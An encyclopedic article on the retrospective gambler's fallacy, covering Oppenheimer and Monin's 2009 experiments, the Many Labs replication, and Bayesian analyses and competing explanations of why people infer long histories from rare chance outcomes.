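# The retrospective gambler's fallacy: inferring long histories from unusual outcomes

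## The inference and why it fails

The retrospective gambler's fallacy is the mistake of judging that more trials came before an unusual chance outcome than before an ordinary one. A trial is one run of a chance process, such as a coin toss or a roll of dice. Oppenheimer and Monin named the effect in *The retrospective gambler's fallacy* (2009) and found it in three studies. The Many Labs project replicated it in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), which retested 13 psychological effects across 36 samples of participants.

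In one of the 2009 scenarios, people imagine walking past a man in a casino as he rolls three dice. Some imagine that he rolls three sixes, and others imagine two sixes and a three. Both groups estimate how many times he had rolled the dice before they arrived. On average, those who imagine three sixes give larger numbers.

The man may have sat down a minute ago or at noon, so any single answer, such as 5 or 500, can be reasonable, depending on what you believe about casinos. The mistake is to give a different number after a triple six than you would after two sixes and a three.

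### The next roll and the earlier ones

The better-known gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely on the next independent trial. Trials are independent when the result of one does not change the probabilities of any other. Rolls of dice are independent because they neither influence each other nor share a common cause, as Friederich (2018) explains in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler’s Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*. A gambler who has watched 35 throws of two dice without a double six may feel that one is due, but its chance on the next throw is still 1 in 36. Noor and Payró (2026), in *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler’s Fallacy*, cite a casino study by Croson and Sundali in which more than 65% of roulette players bet against a colour that had just come up five times in a row.

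Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, trace the gambler's fallacy to representativeness, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how much it looks like a typical product of its source. Most people think that six tosses of a fair coin are more likely to come out H-T-H-T-T-H than H-H-H-T-T-T or H-H-H-H-T-H. All three sequences have the same probability, 1 in 64, but the first looks more typical of a fair coin. A related error, which Tversky and Kahneman call the law of small numbers, is the belief that small samples closely resemble the process that produced them. They found it even among experienced research psychologists.

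Anyone who holds this belief will expect chance to correct itself. After five heads, a tail seems due because it would bring the sequence closer to half and half. The proportion of heads does tend towards half in the long run, but only because later tosses dilute the early surplus. If 100 more tosses follow the five heads and split evenly, the total is 55 heads in 105, or 52%. If 1,000 follow instead and split evenly, the total is 505 in 1,005, or 50.2%, though heads still outnumber tails by five.

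Oppenheimer and Monin reasoned that the same belief should distort guesses about the past. Someone who thinks that rare outcomes do not belong in small samples, and who has just seen a rare outcome, can doubt that the process is random or suppose that the sample was large. The second response is the retrospective gambler's fallacy. Guessing that the toss just before a run of heads was a tail would mirror the ordinary fallacy more exactly. Oppenheimer and Monin mention that version and knew of no test of it, but they studied guesses about the number of earlier trials.

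The retrospective gambler's fallacy differs slightly from the inverse gambler's fallacy. In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking gave that name to inferring from a remarkable chance outcome that many other trials have taken place, and he said that one argument for the existence of many universes rests on this error. Hacking's reasoner does not know whether there were any other trials, whereas the reasoner in the casino scene knows there were earlier rolls but not how many.

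### The calculation

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, use it in its odds form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Prior odds compare two hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither.

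Suppose you know that the man has rolled either 10 times or 200 times, counting the roll you see, and you think the two are equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. He rolls a triple six. The probability of that was 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/216, whether this is his tenth roll or his two-hundredth. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. For two sixes and a three, the probability is 3/216, or 1/72, because the three can fall on any of the three dice. This probability is also the same under both hypotheses, so the odds again stay at 1 to 1.

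Nothing here depends on the numbers 10 and 200. For any number of rolls n,

P(n rolls, given a triple six now) = P(triple six now, given n rolls) × P(n rolls) / P(triple six now)

With fair dice and independent rolls, the first term on the right is 1/216 for every n. The denominator is therefore also 1/216, so the two cancel and leave P(n rolls), the probability you started with. They cancel whenever the number of earlier rolls doesn't affect the present one. Someone who raises their estimate of n after seeing a triple six is reasoning as if it does, which is also the roulette player's error.

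### "On this roll" and "at some point"

Now change the evidence. You have seen no roll at all, but the croupier mentions that a triple six came up at some point in the man's session. The chance of at least one triple six is 1 minus the chance of none:

in 10 rolls: 1 − (215/216)^10 ≈ 0.045

in 200 rolls: 1 − (215/216)^200 ≈ 0.605

The likelihood ratio is about 13 to 1 in favour of the long session, which raises that session's probability from 50% to about 93%. The inference from a rare outcome to a long history is sound here, and it is stronger when the outcome is rarer. If the croupier had reported two sixes and a three, the probability of the long session would have risen only to 88%. Oppenheimer and Monin suspect that people confuse evidence that an unlikely event happened at some point in a sequence with evidence that it happened at a particular point.

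The croupier's argument does not apply to the visitor, even though anyone who sees a triple six also knows that one came up at some point. The croupier's report favours the long session because a triple six has 200 chances to occur in 200 rolls and only 10 in 10 rolls. The visitor knows more exactly that it occurred on the roll they saw, which makes the other rolls irrelevant. The probability of a triple six on that roll is 1/216, however long the session.

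### Rolling until it happens

We can also infer a long history from a rare outcome when the man keeps rolling until he gets it. The waiting time is the number of trials until a given outcome first appears. If the outcome has probability p on each independent trial, the mean waiting time is 1/p. To see why, call the mean E. The man must roll at least once. With probability 1 − p he fails and can expect to need E more rolls. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

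The mean wait is 216 rolls for a triple six, 72 for two sixes and a three, and 36 for a double six on two dice. The medians are lower because a few very long waits pull the mean up. About 63% of people rolling for a triple six will have one by roll 216. Oppenheimer and Monin simulated 10,000 runs of each case and got medians of 150, 51 and 25 rolls, almost exactly the values the formula gives. The table shows the waiting times alongside the two kinds of evidence, again starting from even odds between 10 rolls and 200.

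| Outcome | Chance on one roll | Probability of 200 rolls after seeing it on this roll | Probability of 200 rolls after learning it came up at some point | Mean waiting time | Median waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sixes on three dice | 1/216 | 50% | 93% | 216 | 150 |
| Two sixes and a three on three dice | 1/72 | 50% | 88% | 72 | 50 |
| Two sixes on two dice | 1/36 | 50% | 80% | 36 | 25 |

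Runs of coin tosses need a different formula, because a failed run can end at any toss and the next attempt starts immediately after it. The chance of five heads in five tosses is 1/32, but the mean wait for five heads in a row is 62 tosses. To complete a run of five, a person must first complete a run of four and then toss once more, and half the time that toss is a tail and the count returns to zero. The mean for each length of run is therefore twice the mean for the length below it, plus 2, which gives means of 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62 tosses for runs of one to five heads. Oppenheimer and Monin's simulation gave a mean of 63 for five heads and 14 for three.

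Suppose one man has agreed to leave the casino as soon as he rolls a triple six, and another as soon as he rolls a double six. If you meet them both as they leave, you should expect the first to have rolled about six times as often as the second.

Oppenheimer and Monin concede to an imagined critic that a streak of five heads would suggest a longer sequence if the coin-flipper had been trying for five heads and kept going until he got them. They answer that the man in their scenario had no such goal and that chance decided when the visitor came in. The second point is enough on its own, at least with dice. Suppose the man at the table will stop at his first triple six, and you walk in at a moment unrelated to his progress. As long as he is still rolling, his next roll has a 1/216 chance of success, whether it is his second or his two-hundredth, so the likelihood ratio is again 1. You learn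 from the triple six that he is about to stop, but not how long he has been rolling. The inference was sound at the door because each man's success determined when you met him.

### Loaded dice and long sessions

Two other thoughts may occur to the visitor in the casino, and both can be correct.

He may wonder whether the dice are fair. Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that a coincidence strikes people as big to the degree that it is evidence for a process with some regularity rather than a random one. Dice that land on six half the time give a triple six with probability 1/8, against 1/216 for fair dice, a likelihood ratio of 27. If one set of dice in a thousand is loaded this way, a single triple six raises the probability that these dice are loaded from 0.1% to about 2.6%. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's own model for coins compares a fair coin with one whose bias is equally likely to be anything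 from 0 to 1. On that model, five heads in a row are 5.3 times as probable from the coin of unknown bias, while a particular sequence of three heads and two tails is almost twice as probable from the fair coin.

So a streak can be evidence about the coin or dice that produced it, even though a fair coin yields every sequence of five flips with the same probability. But that evidence bears on the number of earlier rolls only if the visitor also believes that people with loaded dice play for longer, or for less time, than other people.

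The visitor may also reflect that he came in at a random moment, and that long sessions take up more of the evening than short ones. A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the same effect with buses that arrive at random, on average 15 minutes apart. A passenger who turns up at noon each day and measures the time between the previous bus and the next gets an average of about 30 minutes, because he is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one. Downey (2015), in *The Inspection Paradox Is Everywhere*, applies the point to *Orange Is the New Black*, the memoir by Piper Kerman, who spent 13 months in prison and was surprised at how long the other women's sentences were. Someone who enters a prison at a random time and picks a prisoner at random is more likely to pick one with a long sentence.

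In the casino this effect can be large. Suppose that half of all sessions last 10 rolls and half last 200, and that everyone rolls at the same speed. A visitor who arrives at a random moment is 20 times as likely to walk in on a long session as on a short one, so even before he sees a roll, he should be about 95% sure that the session is a long one. If he then sees a triple six, the figure stays the same because the likelihood ratio is 1, as it would be if he saw a two, a four and a five.

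## The 2009 experiments and the Many Labs replication

Any single guess can be reasonable, so Oppenheimer and Monin looked for the fallacy by comparing average guesses for different outcomes. If two groups have similar beliefs about how long people keep flipping coins or rolling dice, their average guesses should be about equal, whatever outcome each group imagines.

### Coins

In Study 1, 108 Stanford undergraduates filled in a one-page survey in a packet of unrelated questionnaires. They imagined walking into a room and seeing a man flip a coin five times. In one version all five flips came up heads, and in the other three did. Students who imagined five heads guessed, on average, that he had flipped the coin 16.2 times before they came in, while the others guessed 8.7.

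The difference was statistically significant (t(106) = 2.17, p < .05), so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in twenty. Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two group means in standard deviations, was 0.42.

The guesses varied widely. If a gap of 7.5 flips is 0.42 standard deviations, the standard deviation was about 18, which is more than either average. No guess could be below zero, so most must have been low and a few very high, and those few can change an average a lot. Oppenheimer and Monin removed one guess that lay more than five standard deviations from the mean.

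They also saw a flaw in the materials. The survey did not specify the order of the three heads and two tails, which could have been H-T-H-T-H or T-T-H-H-H, while five heads can come in only one order. That vagueness might have made students less confident and so lowered their guesses. Five heads are also both less probable than three heads and two tails and less typical of a fair coin, and the study could not show which difference mattered.

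### Dice

Study 2a used the casino scene in three versions of a survey given to 80 Stanford undergraduates. The average guess was 34.2 earlier rolls for three sixes on three dice, 10.6 for two sixes on two dice, and 3.2 for two sixes and a three. The average guess was about three times as high for the double six as for two sixes and a three, although the double six is twice as likely.

The three averages differed in an overall test (F(2, 77) = 4.8, p < .05). Oppenheimer and Monin also compared the outcomes in pairs and got t values of 1.94, 2.32 and 2.65, with d between 0.56 and 0.69. They report all three comparisons as significant at the .05 level, but t(47) = 1.94 reaches that level only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test requires a t of at least 2.01.

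Oppenheimer and Monin do not label the three t values. The Many Labs team later used d = 0.69, which corresponds to the largest of them, as the original effect for three sixes against two sixes and a three. If that is right, the t value of 1.94 comes from a comparison involving the double six, and the degrees of freedom imply that only about 20 students imagined that outcome. The finding that three sixes drew higher guesses than two sixes and a three was therefore better supported than the findings about the double six.

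A sceptic could object that the survey forced students to write down a number even if they thought the roll was uninformative. Oppenheimer and Monin reply that such students would have answered at random, which would not produce reliable differences between groups. Study 2b addresses the objection more directly by having each participant judge two outcomes, so that anyone who thought the outcome irrelevant could give the same answer twice. Thirty-one people at the Princeton student center received candy for judging a roll of three sixes and a roll of a two, a four and a five.

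Half of the participants gave the same estimate for both rolls. The 28 people who gave usable numbers still estimated an average of 20.4 earlier rolls for the three sixes and 12.7 for the mixed roll, a significant difference on a logarithmic scale (t(27) = 2.67). Among those whose estimates differed, the gap must have averaged about 15 rolls. So the fallacy is common but far from universal, at least when people can see both outcomes side by side.

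In their report of the dice studies, Oppenheimer and Monin describe 20.4 as "more than three times as long" as 12.7, but the ratio is 1.6. Their d of 0.88 for this comparison also looks too high, because a paired t of 2.67 with 28 people corresponds to about half a standard deviation of the differences. The averages and t values do not depend on the stated ratio or d.

### Everyday stories

Study 3 used everyday events instead of coins and dice. Oppenheimer and Monin wrote 16 short stories about a person doing some activity, each with a common and a rare ending. In one, a boy playing on a beach finds either some shells or a fish skeleton. They dropped one story because a misprint changed "stuck in traffic" to "struck in traffic".

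The participants were 31 Princeton students and staff, one of whom was excluded for not following the instructions. Each person read only rare endings or only common ones, and guessed how many times the character had done the same thing before. About ten minutes later, everyone saw both endings of every story and rated from 1 to 10 how likely each was.

The table gives the results for all 15 stories, with the figure for the supposedly rare ending first in each cell. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest fifths of the guesses.

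| Story (rare ending / common ending) | Mean guess | Trimmed mean | Rated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats undercooked meat: gets sick / does not | 0.5 / 26.4 | 0.3 / 3.7 | 6.0 / 4.4 |
| Basketball team: five-game / one-game winning streak | 6.9 / 3.1 | 5.7 / 2.7 | 4.2 / 8.5 |
| Takes a train: three hours / five minutes late | 16.7 / 24.8 | 8.8 / 13.6 | 2.1 / 7.7 |
| Buys a lottery ticket: wins / does not | 78,287 / 39.4 | 857.9 / 22.6 | 1.3 / 8.7 |
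| Cheats on taxes: caught / not caught | 10.8 / 2.3 | 5.6 / 1.9 | 4.3 / 5.7 |
| Buys a soda: wins a prize / does not | 637.1 / 67.4 | 141.3 / 3.6 | 1.6 / 9.2 |
| Enters a raffle: wins / does not | 12.7 / 3.9 | 5.7 / 3.2 | 3.1 / 8.0 |
| Telemarketer calls: makes a sale / gets hung up on | 146.9 / 115.3 | 82.8 / 59.2 | 2.5 / 7.0 |
| Pets a stranger's dog: it bites / it is friendly | 26.0 / 21.3 | 21.6 / 7.6 | 3.8 / 6.8 |
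| Plays on the beach: finds a fish skeleton / shells | 11.4 / 4.9 | 7.0 / 4.2 | 3.2 / 9.0 |
| Miniature golf: hole in one / four strokes | 5.8 / 5.6 | 4.8 / 3.8 | 3.7 / 5.8 |
| Restaurant: seated near a friend / near a window | 4.3 / 8.1 | 3.1 / 6.0 | 2.9 / 5.6 |
| Goes fishing: very large fish / only small ones | 22.5 / 5.6 | 18.8 / 4.6 | 4.2 / 7.6 |
| Buys a used guitar: valuable / out of tune | 7.8 / 2.8 | 7.2 / 2.7 | 2.6 / 8.4 |
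| Unprotected sex: gets pregnant / does not | 7.3 / 11.7 | 6.1 / 4.7 | 6.0 / 4.7 |

The mean is a poor summary of the guesses in the lottery story. For one ending, the mean was 78,287 earlier tickets and the median was 150, almost certainly because one person guessed about a million.

To limit the influence of such answers, Oppenheimer and Monin analysed the logarithm of each guess, after adding 0.5 because zero has no logarithm. They used a mixed-effects model to account for differences between people and between stories in how high the guesses tended to be. Rare endings raised the logarithm by 0.74 (standard error 0.27, p = .006), which means that guesses were about twice as high after a rare ending (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 3.6 times).

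The model assumes that a rare ending has the same effect in every story. But the effect seems to vary in the table, where the gap is large for fishing, almost zero for golf and reversed for the restaurant. A model that let the effect vary would probably have given a wider interval, so the study is weaker evidence about untested stories than its p-value suggests.

Oppenheimer and Monin also asked whether the effect depended on how unlikely people found the endings. When they added each person's likelihood rating to the model, the effect of the rare ending fell from 0.74 to 0.18 and was no longer significant. The rating did predict the guesses, which were about 15% lower for each extra point of likelihood. Statisticians call this pattern mediation, and one would expect it if rare endings raise guesses because they seem unlikely. But people gave the ratings after the guesses, so someone who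 had just decided that a man bought 150 tickets before he won might have rated winning as less likely for that reason.

Raw means for four stories were in the opposite direction to the prediction: the undercooked meat, the late train, the restaurant and the unprotected sex. The meat and unprotected sex stories still fit the mediation account. Participants thought that sickness and pregnancy were each more likely than not, so guesses were still higher for the ending they found less likely. The unprotected sex story is weaker evidence because its reversal depends on a few large guesses and disappears with trimmed means.

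The train and restaurant stories do not fit the fallacy. People rated a three-hour delay and a seat near a friend as the less likely endings, but guessed shorter histories for them. Everyday knowledge may explain both results. A five-minute delay suggests a commuter train that the man takes every day, while a three-hour delay suggests a long journey that he makes less often. A restaurant may keep its window tables for regular customers, so a window seat may suggest more past visits.

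If so, the participants were reasoning sensibly in those two stories, and their higher guesses in some of the others may have been sensible too. Earlier rolls of fair dice cannot affect the current one, but practice can affect how well a person fishes, plays golf or sells things by phone. Someone who lands a very large fish may well have fished more often than someone who catches only small ones. A basketball team on a five-game winning streak must have played at least five games, while a team on a one-game streak may have played only one.

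The lottery, the soda and the raffle are more like the casino, because the customer's experience doesn't change the odds. In all three, guesses were higher after a win, even when comparing trimmed means. These three scenarios are the best evidence in Study 3 that the fallacy extends beyond dice and coins, though only about 15 people read each ending.

### The Many Labs replication

The Many Labs project tested the casino scene on a far larger scale. Its organisers recruited 36 samples in 2013, 25 in the United States and the rest in countries including Brazil, Malaysia, Poland and Turkey. Twenty-seven samples took part in a laboratory and nine online. *Data from investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that each participant worked through 12 studies in 15 to 25 minutes, and that the organisers excluded anyone who did not finish. The casino question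 came at a random point in the set, and its position did not detectably affect the result.

The Many Labs researchers preferred studies with two conditions, so they dropped the double-six condition and compared three sixes with two sixes and a three. In all, 5,942 people answered, about a hundred times as many as in the original comparison.

| | Original comparison (2009) | Many Labs (2014) |
|---|---|---|
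| People | about 59 | 5,942 |
| Cohen's d | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Confidence interval | 0.16 to 1.21 (95%) | 0.54 to 0.68 (99%) |

The replication found nearly the same effect and measured it much more precisely. The precision matters because small original studies had misled people about other effects in the same project. The original experiment on currency priming, in which a faint picture of money was supposed to make people more supportive of the existing social system, had reported a larger effect than the dice experiment (d = 0.80, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.54). *Investigating Variation in Replicability* reported a currency priming effect of −0.02. Nobody could have predicted from the original numbers alone that the dice result would hold up better.

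Two large online samples, of 1,000 and 1,329 people, had much of the weight in the combined estimate, but they do not account for the result, since d is 0.59 when every sample is weighted equally. The effect was significant in the expected direction in 30 of 36 samples (83%), and no sample showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

Samples of this size would miss a real effect often enough to explain the six without a significant result. Suppose that d is exactly 0.61 everywhere and that a site has 90 participants, 45 in each group. The d measured at such a site will vary by chance around 0.61, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. To be significant, it must reach about 0.42, which is 0.9 standard deviations below the true value, so the result will be significant at about 82% of such sites and not at the other 18%. Repeating the calculation with the actual size of each of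 the 36 samples, reduced slightly for people who skipped the question, gives an expected total of about 31 significant results, close to the 30 that the project found.

The effect may still vary a little from place to place. The project estimated that chance does not explain 23% of the variation between samples (a measure called I²), and a test for such variation was just significant (p = .04). For samples of these sizes, an I² of 23% corresponds to true effects with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 around the average. The effect did not detectably differ between American and other samples (p = .53) or between laboratory and online samples (p = .56), so neither difference seems to explain the variation.

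Statisticians have since used these 36 results to argue about what counts as a successful replication. Hedges and Schauer (2019), in *Consistency of Effects Is Important in Replication*, look for agreement among the true effects in different studies. Their critics Mathur and VanderWeele estimate how many of the true effects exceed some threshold. Hedges and Schauer object that five studies with true effects of 0.1, 0.2, 5, 10 and 20 would all count as positive, although few scientists would regard the last as a replication of the first. The casino results narrowly fail a strict test of agreement but do well on the threshold approach, since true effects that vary by about 0.1 around an average of 0.61 would nearly all be above zero.

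Extreme guesses add uncertainty to the size of the effect. The Many Labs team changed its planned analysis for a few tasks with highly erratic answers. The article mentions the anchoring questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, but does not say whether the dice guesses were also affected. Trimming or transforming skewed answers can change d considerably, so the closeness of 0.61 to the original 0.69 may partly depend on how extreme guesses were treated. Klein and colleagues published both the raw and the cleaned data, so others can try different treatments.

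The project also tested only one pair of outcomes in one setting. It left out the double six, the coins, the everyday stories and the side-by-side comparison of Study 2b. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer welcomed the result but pointed out that no laboratory had tried other rolls, such as three threes, or other settings, such as a lottery or a horse race. They wrote that a single scenario would not have convinced them, however many laboratories repeated it, and they put more trust in the variety of Study 3. The Many Labs team agreed in its reply that it had tested only one version of each effect.

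The comparison between three sixes and two sixes and a three is therefore the only one with strong evidence. An online replication atlas at FORRT, an open-research organisation, lists Many Labs as the only replication of Oppenheimer and Monin.

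## Why people make the inference

The comparison that Many Labs replicated does not show why people make the inference. Three sixes are less likely than two sixes and a three, take longer to obtain, and look less like a typical roll. Any of these differences could raise people's guesses. People may believe in the law of small numbers, answer an easier question than the one asked, or misunderstand the question.

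### Rare events and long records

Oppenheimer and Monin favour the law of small numbers, on which three sixes seem less strange if the man has been rolling all evening.

Inferring a long history goes a step beyond the ordinary gambler's fallacy. A person who thinks a tail is due after five heads need not think that many flips came before them. Noor and Payró's model offers a possible link between the two beliefs. In it, a person expects each toss to bring the overall share of heads closer to some benchmark, such as one half. This expectation depends on the overall share rather than the streak, so after H-H-H-H-T-H the person still expects a tail because there have been too many heads. In a long record, a few extra heads barely change the share, so there may be less to correct.

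Suppose, as one simple rule that fits the model, that a person takes the probability of each outcome to be proportional to 1 minus the distance between the resulting share of heads and one half. After a single head, another head would put the share at 100%, a distance of 0.5, and a tail would put it at exactly 50%. The person therefore gives a second head a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 1/3. If there were no earlier flips, five heads in a row have a probability of

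1/2 × 1/3 × 3/8 × 2/5 × 5/12 = 1/96

If 50 heads and 50 tails came first, five more heads raise the share of heads only to 52%. The same rule then gives those five heads a probability of about 1/33, close to the true 1/32. For this person, five heads favour the long history over no history by about 3 to 1. Three heads and two tails favour no history by about 1.2 to 1.

Someone with this belief could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still commit the retrospective gambler's fallacy, because their mistake would be about how coins behave. But this depends on how they expect the coin to correct itself. The model also covers people who react to the number of surplus heads instead of the share of heads. For them, 50 heads and 50 tails leave nothing to correct, so they would consider five heads equally likely with or without the earlier flips.

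### Answering a different question

Oppenheimer and Monin also suggest attribute substitution, Kahneman and Frederick's term for answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Nobody can tell from one roll how long a stranger has been playing. It is easier to estimate how many rolls you would expect to need to get three sixes, which does depend on the outcome, and to give that number instead.

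A participant could give the same number after misreading the task to mean that the man had kept rolling until he got three sixes. The scenarios discourage this reading, but participants in the 2009 studies were not asked how they had understood the question.

If people did give waiting times, they greatly underestimated them, since the mean guess for a triple six was about a sixth of the true mean wait. Waiting times also cannot explain the answers of people in Study 2b who gave the same number for both rolls.

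The feeling that streaks take a long time to appear has some basis for coin flips. *Randomness in binary sequences* describes research showing that a short series of flips is much more likely to lack H-H-H-H-H-H than H-T-T-H-T-H. Any particular six flips are equally likely to produce either sequence, but the mean wait is 126 flips for the six heads and 66 for the mixed pattern. Runs of six heads can overlap, since seven heads in a row contain two of them, so they tend to occur in clusters with longer gaps in between. Students in the coin study may have experienced such gaps. Separate rolls of dice do not overlap, so this cannot explain the casino results.

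### The double six

The double six helps separate these explanations because it is more likely than two sixes and a three but looks less random. The table compares the guesses from Study 2a with the waiting times for the exact roll and for any roll with the same pattern of matching dice.

| Roll | Mean wait for this exact roll | Mean wait for any roll with this pattern | Mean guess of earlier rolls |
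|---|---|---|---|
| Three sixes on three dice | 216 | 36 (all three match) | 34.2 |
| Two sixes on two dice | 36 | 6 (both match) | 10.6 |
| Two sixes and a three on three dice | 72 | 2.4 (exactly two match) | 3.2 |

Rolling two sixes and a three takes twice as long, on average, as rolling a double six, yet students inferred a shorter history of rolling from it. Correct waiting times for the exact rolls therefore cannot explain their answers.

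Representativeness can explain this result. About a sixth of all dice should show a six, but all of the dice do in a double six and two thirds do in the other roll. The double six looks less typical, so the law of small numbers implies a longer history for it. The result is also compatible with substitution or misreading, provided that people judged the waiting time by how odd the roll looked.

Another possibility, which Oppenheimer and Monin do not discuss, is that students saw two sixes and a three as "a pair and something else", which comes up on 42% of rolls. The waits for patterns in the table fall in the same order as the guesses and are fairly close to them, though the closeness may be an accident because guesses in these studies vary so much. The wait and the guess are not close in Study 2b, where people guessed 12.7 earlier rolls before a two, a four and a five, although more than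 half of all rolls show three different numbers. Still, a student could have misread the question, correctly estimated the wait for a pattern, and ranked the three rolls as the participants did.

The comparison is also statistically weak, because few students imagined the double six and Many Labs did not test it.

### The flip before the streak

Matthews (2010), in *The gambler's fallacy in retrospect*, ran the more direct test that Oppenheimer and Monin had described but not tried. His 207 participants, aged 16 to 78, read either that a fair coin had landed heads four times in a row or that a basketball player who makes about half his practice shots had just made four in a row. They either predicted the next outcome or guessed the one just before the streak. They answered on a scale from 1 (certain that it differed from the streak) to 9 (certain that it matched), with 5 as neutral.

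In the coin scenario, the average answer leaned towards tails both for the flip before the streak (t(50) = −3.98, p < .001) and for the next flip (t(52) = −3.85, p < .001). Based on these t values, the averages were 0.56 and 0.53 standard deviations below the neutral point. Basketball answers showed no overall bias about the past or the future (both t < 1). The two scenarios differed significantly (F(1, 203) = 13.38, p < .001, partial η² = .06), while the direction of time had no detectable effect and did not interact with the scenario (both F < 1). As in Study 2b, many people showed no bias, and 5 was the most common answer in every condition.

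Students in Matthews's laboratory class collected much of the data from friends and colleagues, which raises the risk of invented answers or repeat participants. Matthews repeated the analysis on the supervised answers plus a random half of the rest and found the same pattern.

His task avoids the waiting-time misreading because it asks which side the coin landed on, and its scale has no place for the number of flips needed to get four heads. People could still imagine someone who flips until he gets four heads in a row. The flip before that streak must have been a tail, or he would have stopped one flip sooner. But this gives no reason to expect a tail on the next flip after the streak, where the bias was about as large.

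The basketball result fits other evidence that people judge a streak by what they think produced it. In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie (2023) showed people sequences from a random device, a person pursuing a goal and a financial market. Participants mostly expected streaks to continue, and their expectation strengthened as the streaks grew. They expected a reversal only when the source was a random device with a fixed 50% rate.

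Assuming that people trust dice and coins to be random helps with a weakness in the law-of-small-numbers account. *Gestalt approach and cognitive fallacies* notes that psychologists use the same law to explain both the belief that a streak will end and the belief that it will continue. The law alone also doesn't determine whether a suspicious streak will make someone doubt the process or imagine a large sample. If people trust the process, they can only explain the streak by a large sample.

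Matthews's experiment shows that people apply the same belief about chance to the past as to the future. Nobody in it estimated a count, however, so it does not establish that this belief produces the higher counts in the casino.

He also objected to the name "retrospective gambler's fallacy". The gambler's fallacy is usually a judgment about whether a streak will continue, so he wanted to reserve the retrospective name for his own finding that people infer the opposite outcome just before a streak. He proposed calling the 2009 effect "retrospective representativeness" or "retrospective belief in the law of small numbers". He argued that representativeness is only one possible explanation of the gambler's fallacy, and that the 2009 name risks confusing the finding with the theory. But his own names refer to a theory, and the double-six evidence for it is thin. Later work has kept the original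 name, including *Distributional Null Hypothesis Testing with the T distribution* (2020), which reuses the Many Labs data.

Beliefs about randomness also seem to affect memory. Oppenheimer and Monin cite a 2008 paper by Olivola and Oppenheimer, *Randomness in Retrospect*, which found that people who had seen sequences with long streaks often remembered the streaks as shorter than they were. This makes a streak look less out of place, as does assuming that the unseen part of the sequence was longer, which people do in the casino.

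### The puzzle about sample size

Tversky and Kahneman introduced the law of small numbers to describe people who pay too little attention to sample size. People who infer a long session from a rare roll are considering sample size when they shouldn't. If they thought small samples were just like large ones, the roll would give them no reason to imagine a long session.

Oppenheimer and Monin call this a puzzle. They suggest that people have some intuition that sample size matters but misapply it here, and they cite Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's 1997 review of the contradictory evidence on the question.

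Part of the puzzle may come from treating two ideas as one. It is easier to see that buying more lottery tickets gives someone more chances to win than to see that the share of heads will usually be closer to half in 1,000 flips than in 10. A person could understand only the first idea, which is enough to produce the fallacy. There is also evidence that people's beliefs about samples are inconsistent. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) asked each participant many questions about the same data and found that no coherent model could reconcile people's beliefs about sequences with their beliefs about the distribution of outcomes.

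### Choices, probabilities and counts

All of this assumes that the ordinary gambler's fallacy is a mistaken belief about probability. Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025) challenged that assumption in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*. They ran five experiments with 750 participants, who each saw 18 sequences of coloured balls. When the draws were independent, people committed the fallacy when they predicted the next colour, but not when they gave probabilities.

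The researchers also could not reproduce the point predictions by sampling from the probabilities, where someone who thought red was 55% likely would name red 55% of the time. They concluded that the fallacy arises when people decide on an answer, not when they reason about probability.

Two 2026 reanalyses of the same data disagree with the original conclusion. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results and confirmed that the two kinds of answer differ, but found strong evidence of the fallacy in the probabilities too. People expected the colour to change after the most recent draw, and more strongly as a streak grew. *A Gambler’s Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random* reaches the same conclusion and finds that existing theories, including a model based on representativeness, fit both kinds of answer reasonably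 well. The first version of that preprint adds that not all participants showed the fallacy in their probabilities.

The form of the question matters, even if the fallacy appears in both forms. Bradley (2024), in *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events*, showed 201 people 14 tosses of a simulated fair coin at a time and truthfully told them how the tosses were generated. When they bet on the next toss, they tended to bet against recent outcomes. When they estimated how often heads would come next, the same people tended to expect streaks to continue.

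Researchers also dispute whether the ordinary fallacy is irrational. In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, Dorst imagines people who know that two outcomes are equally common but not whether the process tends to switch, tends to repeat or does neither. Independent data look more like the output of a switching process than of a repeating one, so these people rule out repetition faster than switching. After 50 independent outcomes, Dorst's simulated reasoners assign an average probability of 83% to independence, 14% to switching and 3% to repetition, and they expect a switch 51.4% of the time.

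This could explain why Matthews's participants guessed tails on both sides of the streak, but not the longer histories. A coin that tends to switch is less likely to give five heads in a row, but the streak is about as unlikely after 10 flips as after 200.

The casino question asks for a count rather than a choice between two outcomes or a probability. Like a point prediction, it makes people commit to one answer when they have little to go on. If Xiang and colleagues are right, participants might believe that the roll is uninformative and still write a larger number after three sixes because a larger number seems to fit that roll. If they were asked instead for the probability that the man had already rolled more than 50 times, they should give about the same answer for either roll. If the reanalyses are right and the bias is in the probabilities, people should give a higher probability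 after three sixes.

Study 2b is some evidence against the idea that the effect arises only when people settle on an answer. Someone who thinks red and blue are equally likely must still name one, and a slight preference for change is enough to produce the gambler's fallacy. Participants in Study 2b could have written the same number twice, but half wrote different numbers.

Oppenheimer and Monin saw the open-ended count as an advantage because people who have studied statistics can say that the chance of heads is always 50% without believing it. Asking for a count prevents this, but leaves open whether participants had a false belief about probability or only chose a number that seemed to fit.

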